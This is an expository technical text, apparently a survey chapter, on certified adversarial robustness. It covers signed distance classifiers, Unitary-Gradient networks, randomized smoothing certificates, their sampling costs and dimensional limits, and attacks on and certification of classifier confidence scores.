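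For a linear classifier's margin to equal the distance to the nearest decision boundary, the weight vectors of any two classes must be exactly 1 apart. With three classes and two input features, they could be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the corners of an equilateral triangle. At the input (3, 1), the scores are 0, 3 and 2.37. The margin between the top two scores is 0.63, which is also the distance to the nearest boundary.

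### Why a gradient of length 1 is not enough

Béthune and colleagues show that a two-class classifier can, in principle, use a signed distance function without losing accuracy. For any classifier whose class regions are closed sets, there is a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same decisions and has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on known distances to a snowflake curve with very sharp corners. With photographs, nobody knows the ideal boundary, so there are no distances to train on.

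Brau and Rossolini's group instead build the gradient condition into the network. They prove that if a function is smooth around its own boundary and its gradient has length 1 there, it equals the signed distance near the boundary. The argument has three steps:

1. Start on the boundary, where the output is 0, and follow the gradient. The output rises by 1 per unit of distance, so after a path of length $t$ it is $t$.
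2. Any other path from the boundary to the same point must also raise the output from 0 to $t$. The output can't rise faster than 1 per unit of distance, so no path is shorter than $t$.
3. The distance from that point to the boundary is therefore $t$, the same as the output.

A 1996 theorem by Sakai implies that requiring a smooth function to have a gradient of length 1 on the whole space forces it to be affine, meaning linear plus a constant. In one dimension, the slope of a smooth function can't change from 1 to −1 without passing through 0, so the function has to be a straight line. The circle function avoids this restriction because it has no gradient at the centre, where every point of the boundary is equally close.

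A network that met the condition everywhere would be a linear classifier, and those do badly on photographs. Brau and colleagues therefore require it only almost everywhere, which allows kinks where the gradient jumps. One small function shows what this costs:

$$f(x) = 2 - \big|\,|x - 3| - 1\,\big|$$

Its graph is a zigzag through (0, 0), (2, 2), (3, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 0). The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the kinks, and the boundary consists of the points 0 and 6.

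| Input $x$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Boundary distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The output equals the distance to the boundary up to a distance of 2, as expected from the theorem. At $x = 3$, the output is 1 and the boundary is 3 away, so the certificate covers only a third of the distance. The certificate is still sound because the output never exceeds the distance.

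The formula for the nearest adversarial example fails here too. At $x = 2.9$ the output is 1.1 and the slope is −1, so the formula gives 2.9 + 1.1 = 4, where the output is 2 and the class hasn't changed.

The true signed distance also has a kink at $x = 3$, a peak where both boundary points are equally far away. The zigzag has a valley there instead, which is possible because a gradient of length 1 rules out flat stretches but not valleys.

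### The Unitary-Gradient Neural Network

Brau and colleagues call their design the Unitary-Gradient Neural Network. The gradient of a score difference is the product of the layers' matrices of derivatives, $J_1$ to $J_n$, with the difference between two rows of the last layer's weights in front:

$$\nabla(F_i - F_j) = (W_i - W_j)\, J_n \cdots J_1$$

If every $J_k$ satisfies $J_k J_k^\top = I$, multiplying a row vector by $J_k$ doesn't change its length. The gradient then has length 1 whenever $\|W_i - W_j\|_2 = 1$.

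This is stricter than the orthogonality in many other 1-Lipschitz networks, because no layer may have more outputs than inputs. For example, a widening layer could output two copies of a number, each multiplied by 0.71. That preserves the size of every change, but if the next layer subtracts one copy from the other, the result and its gradient are always zero. Networks with widening layers can therefore have gradients much shorter than 1.

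ReLU is unsuitable because its slope is 0 for negative inputs. An activation that treats each number separately must have slopes of 1 or −1, and the absolute value is the simplest nonlinear choice. It also creates valleys. The zigzag function is in effect a small network with two absolute values and weights of 1 and −1. MaxMin also meets the condition. Replacing the usual activations with the absolute value in three earlier 1-Lipschitz networks lowered their accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points on normalized inputs.

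Image networks normally start with three colour channels and add more with each convolution, but under the condition, a convolution can't add channels. The Unitary-Gradient Neural Network instead adds them by rearranging each 2-by-2 square of pixels into one position with four times as many channels, so a 32-by-32 picture with 3 channels becomes a 16-by-16 grid with 12. After five blocks, each with two orthogonal convolutions, the picture is a single position with 3,072 channels. Two orthogonal layers then reduce these to 512 features.

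The last layer needs one row of weights per class, with all rows 1 apart. One version takes an orthogonal matrix and divides it by $\sqrt{2}$, so that

$$\|W_i - W_j\|_2^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} - 0 = 1$$

A second version starts from any matrix and uses an optimizer to bring the distances between its rows close to 1. Brau and colleagues introduced it because short rows can make training harder when there are many classes. In the longer 2022 version of the paper, three optimizer steps brought every distance to within 0.00001 of 1 for ten classes.

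However, the second version can't represent any classifiers that the first can't. Ten points that are all 1 apart always form the same shape, which can only be rotated, reflected or shifted. Shifting every row by the same vector adds the same amount to every score, so the margin doesn't change. The two versions therefore have almost the same accuracy with MaxMin, 72.6% and 72.7%.

The number of features limits the number of classes. In 512 dimensions, at most 513 points can all be at distance 1 from each other, so the tested design would need more features to handle ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

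### How tight the certificates are

To measure how tight the certificates are, Brau and colleagues divided each one by an estimate of the true distance to the boundary, which they found with a slow search. Like any attack, the search gives only an upper bound on that distance, so the true ratios may be slightly higher than the reported ones.

These are the average ratios for CIFAR-10. "Normalized" means the images were shifted and rescaled channel by channel before entering the network. With pixel limits, the search had to stay within the range of valid pixel values.

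| Network | Normalized, no limits | Raw, no limits | Normalized, with limits | Raw, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| LargeConvNet | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| LipConvNet5 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Unitary-Gradient | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The new network has the tightest certificates in every column. Its 0.96 suggests that valleys do little damage around typical test pictures, although the average covers only the 7,316 of 10,000 pictures that the network classified correctly and on which the search converged. Its lead over the best older network is largest in the first column and much smaller for raw pictures with pixel limits (0.71 against 0.58).

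Pixel limits lower the ratio of the classifier's output to the distance an attacker has to cover, because the nearest boundary point may not be a valid image. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.1 and 0.9, and the boundary is where they add up to 0.5. The nearest boundary point is (−0.15, 0.65), at a distance of 0.35, but no pixel can have a negative value. The nearest valid image on the boundary is (0, 0.5), at a distance of 0.41. A perfect signed distance classifier would still output 0.35, which is 86% of the distance the attacker has to cover.

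Tight certificates don't make a network robust. A certificate of 0.24 could come from a true distance of 0.25 (a ratio of 0.96) or a true distance of 0.46 (a ratio of 0.52). The second network is harder to attack, although its certificate is a less accurate estimate of the true distance.

### Accuracy and the enlarged pictures

On normalized 32-by-32 images, the best Unitary-Gradient network reached 72.7% accuracy, below the 78.0% to 79.0% of the three older networks. On raw images, it reached 70.6%, within the older networks' range of 66.4% to 72.2%.

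Brau and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the small size of the images. By the last two blocks, a 32-by-32 image has shrunk to grids of 4 by 4 and 2 by 2, which leave little spatial detail for convolutions to process. They therefore enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, which raised accuracy on raw inputs to 78.5%.

Enlarging a picture also changes what a radius means. The paper doesn't name the enlargement method, but the simplest one repeats each pixel. Going from 32 to 256 pixels a side turns every pixel into an 8-by-8 block, so each change to the small picture appears 64 times in the large one. This multiplies the change's L2 size by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. A certified radius of 0.5 on the enlarged picture then covers changes of only up to 0.0625 to the original, or about 16 grey levels in one colour channel of one pixel.

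Training used the same target radius of 0.5 at every size. If the enlargement repeated pixels, the target became less demanding as the pictures grew:

| Picture size | Accuracy, raw inputs | Target radius in the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 70.4% | 0.5 |
| 64 × 64 | 72.8% | 0.25 |
| 128 × 128 | 76.2% | 0.125 |
| 256 × 256 | 78.5% | 0.0625 |

These figures are for MaxMin with the second version of the last layer. Larger grids may well help, but some of the 8-point gain could come from a weaker robustness requirement.

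The main comparison of certified accuracy has a related problem. It uses 256-by-256 pictures and radii up to 0.5, and the Unitary-Gradient network has the highest certified accuracy at every radius. The older networks can't process pictures of that size, so Brau and colleagues shrank the pictures back to 32 by 32 for them by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which keeps one pixel from each block. An attacker can put the whole change into the pixels that are kept, so the older networks' certified radii are the same as they would be on the 32-by-32 pictures.

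Averaging each block would have been a fairer choice. If the enlargement repeated pixels, averaging recovers the original picture exactly, so accuracy would stay the same. A change of L2 size $\varepsilon$ to the large picture shifts the averages by at most $\varepsilon/8$, so the older networks' certified radii would be eight times larger without retraining. The published comparison can't show that the new network is more robust.

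A comparison at the original image size of 32 by 32 avoids the problem. In the longer version of the paper, Brau and colleagues report that the new network's certified accuracy drops at the same relative rate as the older networks' at this size. The tighter certificates brought no clear gain in certified accuracy on these images.

### Few successors since 2023

*Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 paper by Brau and three other colleagues, names only two works on signed distance classifiers, both from 2023. The first is the paper on Unitary-Gradient networks, and the second is *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. The second uses a network to measure the distance to the data instead of to a boundary between classes, an approach discussed in a later section. Most work on Lipschitz networks has aimed at higher certified accuracy instead.

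The idea has had some use outside classification. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) trains networks of about 330,000 parameters to output the distance to the surface of a geometric shape. Competing methods for this task can train on true distances computed from the shape beforehand, which isn't possible with photographs.

*The Price of Robustness* (Von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) uses the signed distance function in proofs about a classifier's average boundary distance. It uses this average rather than the Lipschitz constant of the scores, which depends on how the scores are scaled. Under assumptions about the spread of the data and the noise in the labels, the paper proves that a classifier can fit its training data almost perfectly and also keep a large average distance only if it has roughly as many parameters as training examples times input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that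 product is about 154 million, though the theorem leaves constant factors open and the relevant dimension may be lower than the pixel count. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances.

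## Randomized smoothing, where a vote share gives a radius

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including one whose internals the certifying program can't access, while Lipschitz networks and signed distance classifiers need special layers throughout. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, has the classifier label them, and takes the class with the most votes. That class's share of the votes gives a certified L2 radius.

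Lécuyer and colleagues first proved such a guarantee, using inequalities from data privacy research, but their radii were much smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the votes alone, and most later work uses their formula.

### The radius formula

Let $f$ be the base classifier, and let $\varepsilon$ be the noise, a list of independent normally distributed numbers, one per colour value, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $\hat f$ predicts the class that $f$ is most likely to give a noisy copy:

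$$\hat f(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big)$$

Call the probability of the most likely class $p_A$ and that of the runner-up $p_B$. The smoothed classifier's prediction is then the same for every change with an L2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse function. For example, $\Phi(1.28) = 0.90$, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.90) = 1.28$.

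The runner-up can have at most $1 - p_A$. Putting in that value for $p_B$ gives the simpler formula $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radii are:

| Vote share $p_A$ | $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 1.55 |

Doubling $\sigma$ would double every radius in the table, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise, which lowers the vote shares.

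### The worst case is a flat boundary

Suppose there are only two classes and an attacker changes the picture $x$ by $\delta$. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud centred at $x$, and those of the changed picture form a cloud of the same shape centred at $x + \delta$. Given only that $f$ assigns class A to a share $p_A$ of the first cloud, we want to find the smallest share of the second cloud that it could assign to A.

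A's share of the second cloud is smallest when $f$ assigns A to the points that are most common in the first cloud relative to the second. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics. For two normal clouds of equal width, how common a point is in one cloud relative to the other depends only on how far it lies in the direction of $\delta$. A's region in the worst case is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For the region to contain a share $p_A$ of the first cloud, the boundary must be a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$.

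The attacker's change moves the centre of the cloud towards that boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, which leaves A with a share of

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Class A keeps more than half of the votes as long as the size of the change, $\|\delta\|_2$, is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, a change of size 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the votes, and a change of size 0.64 could reduce its share to 50%. With more than two classes, the runner-up has a separate half-space on the far side, which adds the second term to the formula.

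No method can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone, because the worst-case classifier with those vote shares changes its prediction just beyond $R$.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the formula gives the exact boundary distance. The noise shifts the score difference $w \cdot x + b$ by a normal amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$, so the vote share is

$$p_A = \Phi\Big(\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sigma\,\|w\|_2}\Big)$$

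and $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is $|w \cdot x + b|/\|w\|_2$, whatever the noise level. Smoothing also leaves all the predictions of such a classifier unchanged.

### Why this probability certifies a radius

The linear classifiers A, B and C from the discussion of softmax show the difference between the two kinds of probability. These are their vote shares at $\sigma = 0.5$:

| Classifier | Softmax confidence | Vote share | Certified radius | Boundary distance |
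|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 84% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 99.3% | 84% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 99.3% | 54% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

B differs from A only in temperature, which can't affect a vote because a vote counts only predicted classes. C's input is close to the boundary, so almost half of its noisy copies land on the other side.

Softmax confidence depends on the scores at one point, while the vote share summarises the whole neighbourhood. The noise clouds around two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so their vote shares can't differ much, however erratic the base classifier is. Cohen and colleagues cite later work that makes this precise: $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's vote share changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of L2 distance. This bound is a Lipschitz constant, the premise that softmax confidence lacked, and it comes from the noise instead of the network's weights.

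Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, use this link between confidence and robustness to decide how hard to train on each picture. They have the network classify a few noisy copies of the picture. If it gets all of them right, they search for nearby noise that fools it and train on that. If it gets some wrong, they train only on the easier copies, since training for robustness on a hard picture can reduce accuracy on others.

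A vote share of 99% doesn't mean the prediction has a 99% chance of being correct. You also can't compare vote shares directly across noise levels, since 90% at $\sigma = 1$ certifies a radius of 1.28, while 99% at $\sigma = 0.5$ certifies 1.16.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base network might misclassify inputs in a small region next to $x$, and the vote would hardly change because few noisy copies land there. A system that runs the base network once on the original image therefore has no guarantee.

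### Counting votes

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the program has to estimate it by sampling. The algorithm of Cohen and colleagues works as follows:

1. Label 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Label 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
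4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because reusing the first ones would inflate the share of a class that won the first vote partly by luck. If the candidate gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 98.9%, and the radius is $2.29\sigma$ instead of the $2.33\sigma$ that a 99% share would give.

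The algorithm sets $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$, which can make the certified radius much smaller than necessary when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.6$ and a true $p_B$ of 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the simpler one gives 0.13. But estimating $p_B$ requires bounds on many classes at once, and the standard correction divides the permitted error among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes a less conservative correction, in which the effective number of classes is typically between 3 and 5.

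Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ votes go to one class, the true $p_A$ might be slightly below 1. A class with probability $p$ wins every vote with probability $p^n$, so for an error chance of $\alpha$ the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, and the largest possible radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$:

| Samples | Largest radius, error chance 0.001 | Largest radius, error chance $10^{-12}$ |
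|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50\sigma$ | $0.70\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ | $1.92\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ | $2.78\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ | $3.45\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | $4.35\sigma$ | $4.03\sigma$ |

Hu and colleagues argue that even an error chance of 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The first point is reasonable, because a system that certified ten pictures a second for a year would issue about 315 million certificates, and up to 315,000 of them could be false. But the table shows that the error chance can be reduced with little loss of radius. With 100,000 samples, going from 0.001 to $10^{-12}$ lowers the largest radius by less than 10%, and the radius for the picture with 99,000 votes by about 2%. Quadrupling the samples would restore the original maximum. At $10^{-12}$, the expected number of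 false certificates in that year is about 0.0003, provided the computer draws the noise correctly (a later section covers rounding errors).

### The cost of a certificate

Computation is the bigger obstacle. At 100,000 samples per picture, certifying ten pictures a second requires running the network a million times a second. One of the CIFAR-10 systems described below processes 825 noisy pictures a second on an A100, a data-centre GPU, so it would need about 1,200 A100s to certify ten pictures a second.

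Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image on one GPU. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026).

Predicting a class without computing a radius takes much less compute. With 100 samples, the smoothed ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture and was 65% accurate. It abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 samples. A developer could therefore measure certified accuracy once on a test set and then deploy the classifier without computing radii, but users wouldn't know which of their inputs had a certificate. An attacker could also alter a picture so that the top two classes nearly tie, which would make the classifier abstain even within the certified radius.

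Several groups have tried to avoid the sampling, usually by accepting a weaker guarantee. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then calibrates it once on held-out data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a test that needs a single network run. The test is tuned so that, on average over future inputs, it approves at most 5% that an attacker has flipped. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, it approved 56% of pictures, compared with 70% for smoothing with 2,000 samples. Choosing the label still took 50 runs. The 5% is an average over all inputs, so the errors could be concentrated in one class, such as stop signs.

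*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network as linear around the input and calculates the effect of the noise, which makes certification almost ten times faster. It also reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Such a large gain calls for caution, because networks aren't linear and a radius calculated this way is a proof only if it allows for the approximation error.

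### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

A network trained on clean pictures does badly on noisy ones, so early methods trained the base network on noisy pictures. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise added to an ImageNet picture has a typical L2 size of 194, while certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random noise drowns out the small adversarial change.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the need for special training. They put a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models expect a picture that has been scaled by $\sqrt{a}$ and mixed with noise of standard deviation $\sqrt{1-a}$, where $a$ depends on the step of the generation process. Dividing by $\sqrt{a}$ shows which step matches a given smoothing noise:

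$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-a}{a}$$

The model then estimates the clean picture in one step. Using many steps was far slower and gave lower accuracy, probably because each step adds fresh noise and destroys information about the original. The denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier, so the existing proof of the certificate still applies.

These are the certified accuracies at four L2 radii:

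| Method | Samples | Test pictures | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues, January 2025 | 100,000 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, September 2025 | 10,000 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

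The last row, from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* by Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), seems to be the best result so far. They noticed that the denoiser misestimates some of the noise, so the classifier receives images slightly unlike those it was trained on. To correct this, they search for noise whose denoising errors most disrupt classification, and train the classifier on the resulting images.

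The 74% comes from only 100 test pictures, so its margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and the 3-point lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 could be chance. The 16-point lead at radius 3 is too large to be chance. Hedayatnia and colleagues also used a smaller classifier, with 87 million parameters compared with 305 million.

Certified accuracy depends heavily on the choice of classifier. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, reran the method of Carlini and colleagues with a smaller classifier and got a certified accuracy of 61% at radius 0.5 instead of 71%. Their own model merges denoising and classification into one network. One version reached 62.6% at that radius and took 6 seconds per picture for 10,000 samples, while the slowest diffusion method they tested reached 64.6% and took 52 minutes.

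All these results are well above LipNeXt's 22.4% at radius 1, though LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and need only one run of the network. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 56% of pictures at a radius of 1.5, which is about the size of the change that switched the panda's label to gibbon.

However, no single classifier achieves a whole row of the table, because researchers pick the best noise level for each radius. The classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues gets 79% of unaltered pictures right at the noise level used for radii up to 1.5, and 68% at the level used for larger radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses this by choosing the noise level separately for each picture.

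Picking the best $\sigma$ for each input would invalidate the certificate, since an attacker's change to the input might also change $\sigma$. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate still holds if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified region. They use one smoothed classifier to choose $\sigma$ and certify that choice, and a second to choose the class. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1, this improved certified accuracy by 16% to 20% in relative terms over earlier methods with variable noise. It took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

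### Limits in high dimensions

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies L2 changes. Dividing the L2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of colour values, gives a radius for L-infinity changes, because changing every value by $r$ is an L2 change of $r\sqrt{d}$. For an ImageNet picture $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, so an L2 radius of 1 covers changes of only 0.66 grey levels per value. Covering 8 grey levels would take an L2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 samples, that would require $\sigma$ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to full brightness.

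Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that for a broad class of noise distributions that treat every value independently, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. With noise drawn uniformly from an L-infinity ball, it shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/d$. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the $1/\sqrt{d}$ limit to every smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct class under noise.

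Cohen and colleagues had been more optimistic, arguing that larger images tolerate more noise. If you enlarge an image fourfold in each direction by repeating pixels, averaging each block of 16 cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter, so $\sigma$ can be four times larger. The L2 radius also quadruples, but so does $\sqrt{d}$, so the L-infinity radius stays the same. It shrinks if the added pixels carry new detail that the extra noise would hide.

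For Gaussian noise with a fixed $\sigma$, the upper bound behind the claim that L2 radii shrink with dimension stays roughly constant. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites this bound, which multiplies a factor of $5/\sqrt{d}$ by a typical length of the noise. That length grows as $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the two factors cancel and leave a limit of about $5\sigma$, which is above every radius in the sampling table.

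The limits on L-infinity radii apply to methods that use only the vote probability, so one way to avoid them is to collect more information. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* mentions an algorithm that does this, but it is 100 times slower. The 2023 survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* lists two other approaches, sampling from a second noise distribution and reducing the dimension of the input before smoothing.

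### Classes that disappear

Smoothing can also shrink a class's region or remove it. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional input, where the base classifier assigns one class to a middle interval and another to everything outside it. If the interval is narrower than about $1.35\sigma$, most of the noisy copies fall outside it even when the input is at the interval's centre, so the smoothed classifier never predicts the middle class.

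The example shows how loose a certificate can be. With $\sigma = 1$ and an interval of width 1.3, the outer class gets 51.6% of the votes at the interval's centre, which certifies a radius of 0.04. But the outer class wins the vote at every point, so no perturbation can change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

The effect can be much stronger in high dimensions. Suppose the base classifier assigns a class to a ball of CIFAR-10 pictures with radius 27. The picture at the centre is then 27 from the boundary, far more than any certificate in the tables above. But with $\sigma = 0.5$, nearly all noisy copies of that picture lie about 27.7 away from it, so most fall outside the ball and the class disappears from the smoothed classifier. Real class regions aren't balls, and training on noisy pictures spreads each class over the surrounding noise. Even so, the clean accuracy of the 2019 ImageNet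 classifiers fell from 67% to 44% as $\sigma$ rose from 0.25 to 1.

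## Attacks on confidence scores and guaranteed bounds on them

A certified radius guarantees that no perturbation within it changes the predicted class, but an attacker can still raise or lower the model's confidence. Many systems act on that confidence. For example, a lender might approve only the applicants its model is most confident will repay.

### Changing the confidence and keeping the label

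In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) built an attack that lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises the confidence of wrong ones. It takes one gradient step on the confidence, and if that changes the predicted class, it tries again with a smaller step. Accuracy stays the same, so a lender that monitors only accuracy would not notice its model approving applicants who will default.

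An attack on confidence scores can make smaller changes to the input than an ordinary attack because the input doesn't have to reach the decision boundary. In one example, the attack led EfficientNet to assign a higher confidence score to "tank" for a picture of binoculars than for a picture of a real tank. Under the strongest attack tested, about 20% of EfficientNet's most confident predictions were wrong. The attacker needs to know the true label of every input, which makes large-scale attacks harder.

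Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of pictures and reports 80% confidence on all of them, so its calibration error is zero. An attacker leaves the accuracy unchanged but lowers the confidence to 50% on the correct predictions and raises it to 95% on the wrong ones. The calibration error is now 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.59, or 59 percentage points.

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues tested four attacks of this kind, which raise or lower the confidence in either the true class or the predicted class. These are the calibration errors of two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, for L-infinity changes of up to 2/255 that leave every predicted label unchanged:

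| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| Lower the true class | 47.23% | 11.62% |
| Lower the predicted class | 25.17% | 13.54% |
| Raise the predicted class | 23.72% | 0.91% |
| Raise the true class | 1.06% | 7.36% |

The worst attack on the ordinary network requires the true labels, but an attacker without them can still raise its error to 25%. Adversarial training limited the increase in error to 4.5 points. The adversarially trained network seems to have been underconfident before the attack, since raising its confidence everywhere almost eliminated the error. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training looks less attractive because the adversarially trained network had an error of 20.69% before any attack, while the worst attack raised the ordinary network's error only to 18.79%.

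Emde's group also point out that a company may take a model offline when its calibration gets worse, so an attacker could use these methods to force a shutdown.

When there are many classes, confidence can fall far without the label changing, because the top class needs only slightly more than an equal share of the probability. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, show a photograph of a Samoyed dog that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly with 40.1% confidence. After a small change to the image, the network still gave the correct label, but with 2.3% confidence.

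*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts linked by payments. The attacker adds or removes links. In the paper's example, a fraudster connects to both honest and fraudulent accounts, and the fraud score falls from 99% to 60%, perhaps too low for an automatic block. Changing a single link often flips the label by accident, so the method includes a step that restores it. The attack substantially raised the calibration error in tests with five calibration methods and four datasets.

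Language models can also state their confidence in words, and *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports attacks on these statements in the older models GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. One way of asking for the confidence gave much better calibration than the others but was more vulnerable to attack, so good calibration on ordinary inputs doesn't protect stated confidence from an attacker.

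### Certifying the confidence itself

A guaranteed range for the confidence requires a limit on how fast it can change, which a Lipschitz network already has. With two classes, the margin determines the confidence, and an input change of L2 size $\varepsilon$ moves the margin by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$. For example, if $L = 1$, the temperature is 1 and the margin is 2, the confidence is 88%. After an input change of size up to 0.5, the margin stays between 1.29 and 2.71, so the confidence stays between 78% and 94%.

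For other networks, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the softmax outputs over many noisy copies of the input instead of counting votes. A vote treats a copy classified with 51% confidence exactly like one classified with 99%, whereas the average keeps the difference. If $e$ is the average confidence in a class, the smoothing theorem carries over, and after any change of L2 size up to $r$ the average lies between

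$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(e) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(e) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$, an average confidence of 90% can't leave the range from 78% to 96%.

This simple bound uses only the average score, so it can greatly understate the true radius. Kumar's group illustrate this with a "flat" classifier that gives every noisy copy a score of 0.55, making the average 0.55 too. The simple bound must hold for the worst classifier with that average, which scores 1 on a half-space containing 55% of the copies and 0 everywhere else. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it therefore guarantees an average above one half only for changes smaller than 0.063. But none of the recorded scores was 0 or 1, which rules out that worst classifier. If every noisy copy scores 0.55, so does almost every possible input, because the noise can reach any point. The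 average therefore never changes, and the true radius is infinite.

Their better bound keeps the whole distribution of scores. It picks a series of levels $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_n$ and records the share $p_j$ of copies that score at least $s_j$. Each share behaves like a vote share, so the smoothing theorem limits how far it can fall. Adding up the levels, with $s_0 = 0$, gives a lower bound on the average after the change:

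$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - s_{j-1})\;\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

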